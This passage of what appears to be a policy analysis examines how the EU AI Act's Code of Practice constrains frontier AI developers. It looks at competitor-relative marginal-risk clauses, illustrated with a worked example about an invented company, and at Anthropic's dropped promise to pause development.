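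This is partly unfair to the Code, which requires signatories to justify their tiers and methods to the AI Office. But the public texts support her. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how it set its High and Critical thresholds. The tiers in OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework still contain no numbers, even though the company describes its cyber tiers as measurable. Tier 2 for CBRN risks, for example, begins when a model gives novices "meaningful" help. The August 2025 version of METR's template shows that a company can be more precise. Its example of a cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.

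In November, the Commission asked what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed since their incidents. The answers could be the best evidence available, but they might not show whether the law or the incidents prompted any changes.

### When a competitor releases a riskier model

The law's effect is easier to see when it requires a company to do something its own policy would let it avoid. Marginal-risk clauses are one example. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. All except Meta have signed the Code.

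Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to some baseline. GovAI considers this a sensible measure when the baseline is, for example, a world without AI models or with only those of 2023. The measure becomes a problem when the baseline is a competitor's latest release, because a company may then weaken its own safeguards after a competitor launches a similar model with weaker ones. In an April 2025 clause quoted by AiNews, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises a rigorous check first.

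Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack in a given year is 1% without any capable model, and a competitor's poorly protected model raises it to 3%. If Sollund, the invented company from the worked case, releases a similar model with equally weak safeguards, the chance rises to 3.2%. Sollund's model adds only 0.2 percentage points when the competitor's model is already available, but would add 2 if it were the only one.

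When the competitor then repairs its filter, the chance falls only to 3%, because attackers can switch to Sollund's model. Either company can now say that fixing its own safeguards would achieve almost nothing unless the other does the same. Under a marginal-risk clause, each can be right about its own contribution while together they keep the risk at three times its original level.

The argument for such clauses is stronger when the competitor has published its model's parameters. Nobody can repair or recall downloaded copies, so Sollund's safeguards would never bring the risk back down to 1%. Even then, an amateur may find a chatbot that millions of people already use much easier to use than a model they have to download and run.

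A company can reduce the problem by keeping its baseline fixed. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline when it measures how much its models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A competitor's launch in 2026 doesn't change that baseline, so it can't move OpenAI's model into a lower tier, though it could still affect which safeguards OpenAI requires for the tier.

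When the AI Office limited these clauses to exceptional circumstances in July 2026, it also asked for "evidentiary and procedural safeguards", according to Uuk. Digital Magazin interprets the Office's report to mean that a company must document which competing model it is using as its reference and which checks it still carries out. It's hard to see how a company could provide evidence without naming the other model.

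The word "exceptional" is the main limit on when a company can respond to competitors. Some developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards every few months, so a company that could respond to each release would always have an excuse. Still, the Office left companies more room than Measure 4.2 seems to, since that measure has no exception for bad behaviour by competitors. The Office could have called the clauses incompatible with the Code. Perhaps it didn't because it accepted that each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could mention competitors in them.

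If OpenAI used its clause, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the situation was exceptional, and the Commission could order it to restore the safeguards. That is a real constraint, though a statement at a meeting is a weaker basis for a fine than the Act or the Code. OpenAI has also left the clause out of its Frontier Governance Framework, where it writes that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But OpenAI says that this document and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, so the omission doesn't cancel the clause.

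The five signatories on GovAI's list now have a reason to rewrite their clauses. If one narrows its clause and cites the AI Office, that would be as clear a sign of the law's influence as Anthropic's watermark. The Office's statement to signatories has no direct force for Meta, so the Commission would have to rely on the general duty to mitigate risks in Article 55.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

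Anthropic had long promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next models, but it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic made the change half a year after signing the Code. The Code did not require it to keep that promise, and the AI Office did not publicly object.

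But the Code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks covers development too, and it applies whether or not the company is ahead of its competitors. Suppose Anthropic finds that a model needs better protection against theft than the company can provide, while a competitor is a month behind. Under its old policy Anthropic would have paused, and under the new one it might carry on, but under the Code it would have to stop until the risk was acceptable.

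The Code doesn't let a company offset its own model's risks with the harm a competitor might have done in its place. This applies even if, as Anthropic could argue, a pause would make the world more dangerous by letting a less careful company take the lead.

The weakness is again that Anthropic writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so it could relax them instead of pausing. It would have to justify the new criteria in its Framework and show them to the AI Office, which could object. Outsiders had less leverage over the old promise, which Anthropic could withdraw just by publishing a new policy.

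The Code also covers less than Anthropic's promise did. The promise concerned developing more dangerous models in general, whereas the Act's duties may not apply to a model that a company never places on the EU market. A developer in a close race could keep its most capable model in-house, use it to build the next one, and argue that the Commission has no authority until the developer launches something in the EU.
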